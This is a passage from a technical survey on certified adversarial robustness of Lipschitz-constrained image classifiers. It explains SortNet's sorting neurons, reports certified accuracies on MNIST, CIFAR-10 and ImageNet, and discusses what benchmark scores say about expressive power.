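
Expressive power has influenced the choice of architecture more directly in the maximum norm. Networks with elementwise activations are not expressive enough in this norm, and shallow MaxMin networks cannot easily represent functions such as the maximum of many inputs, so Zhang and colleagues designed SortNet, which is based on sorting. Each SortNet neuron adds its own constants to its inputs, applies an activation such as the absolute value, sorts the results, and takes a weighted sum in which the absolute values of the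 weights add up to at most 1.

Sorting thousands of numbers for every neuron would be slow. Fixing the weights at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, with ρ between 0 and 1, lets training estimate the weighted sum without sorting. Training keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ, sets the others to zero, and takes the maximum. With ρ = ½ and the values 5, 3 and 1, the maximum is 5 with probability ½, 3 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ⅛. The average is 3.375, which equals the weighted sum. With ρ = 0, only the largest value counts, and the neuron becomes an ℓ∞-distance neuron.

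On MNIST, SortNet's certified accuracy is 98.1% at radius 0.1 and 93.4% at radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it is 56.9% at 2/255 and 40.4% at 8/255. These numbers aren't comparable with the Euclidean ones, because changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than twelve times the radius 36/255. A version of SortNet with an ordinary two-layer network on top also set a record on ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, but its certified accuracy was only 9.5%.

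GroupSort networks had only trivial certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3, as one would expect from the theorems about shallow networks that sort pairs. Other comparisons are harder to attribute to expressive power. SortNet did better than ℓ∞-distance networks on every dataset, even though two-layer ℓ∞-distance networks can already represent every Boolean function. Ordinary networks without layer-wise constraints also come close to SortNet on MNIST. With interval bound propagation, a method that tracks the range of every unit through the network, they reach 97.3% at radius 0.1 and 91.8% at radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, SortNet leads such methods by 3 to 6 percentage points.

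### Expressive power and benchmark scores

In the Euclidean norm, a low score can't prove that constrained networks as a class lack the functions needed for a higher one. If any other classifier is robust at radius r around two images and gives them different labels, the images must be more than 2r apart. As the last section explained, large enough constrained networks can certify any radius below r for classes this far apart. So if randomized smoothing, or a person, is more robust than LipNeXt on some set of images, a constrained network exists that does almost as well on those images. This argument isn't in the papers above, and it doesn't show how large that network would have to be.

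A particular architecture can still be too small, and test accuracy is a poor measure of whether it is. Certified accuracy on the training set after long training is better evidence. A high value proves that the network can fit those images, but a low one could mean either that capacity is limited or that training stopped at a poor solution.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about plain ReLU networks. Most of these classifiers use MaxMin or absolute values, and the residual layers contain ReLU but add a copy of the input. For LipNeXt, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson compared MaxMin with absolute values applied to half, three quarters or all of the coordinates. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 was between 72.5% and 73.2% for all four. MaxMin and absolute values on half the coordinates can represent exactly the same functions, but their accuracies differed by 0.2 percentage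 points, so differences of this size needn't reflect expressive power.

High scores don't demonstrate universality either. Certified accuracy depends only on whether the margin at each test image is large enough, while the approximation theorems bound the error at every point of the domain. A classifier could be certified on every test image and still be far from the best 1-Lipschitz function on inputs that don't resemble natural images.
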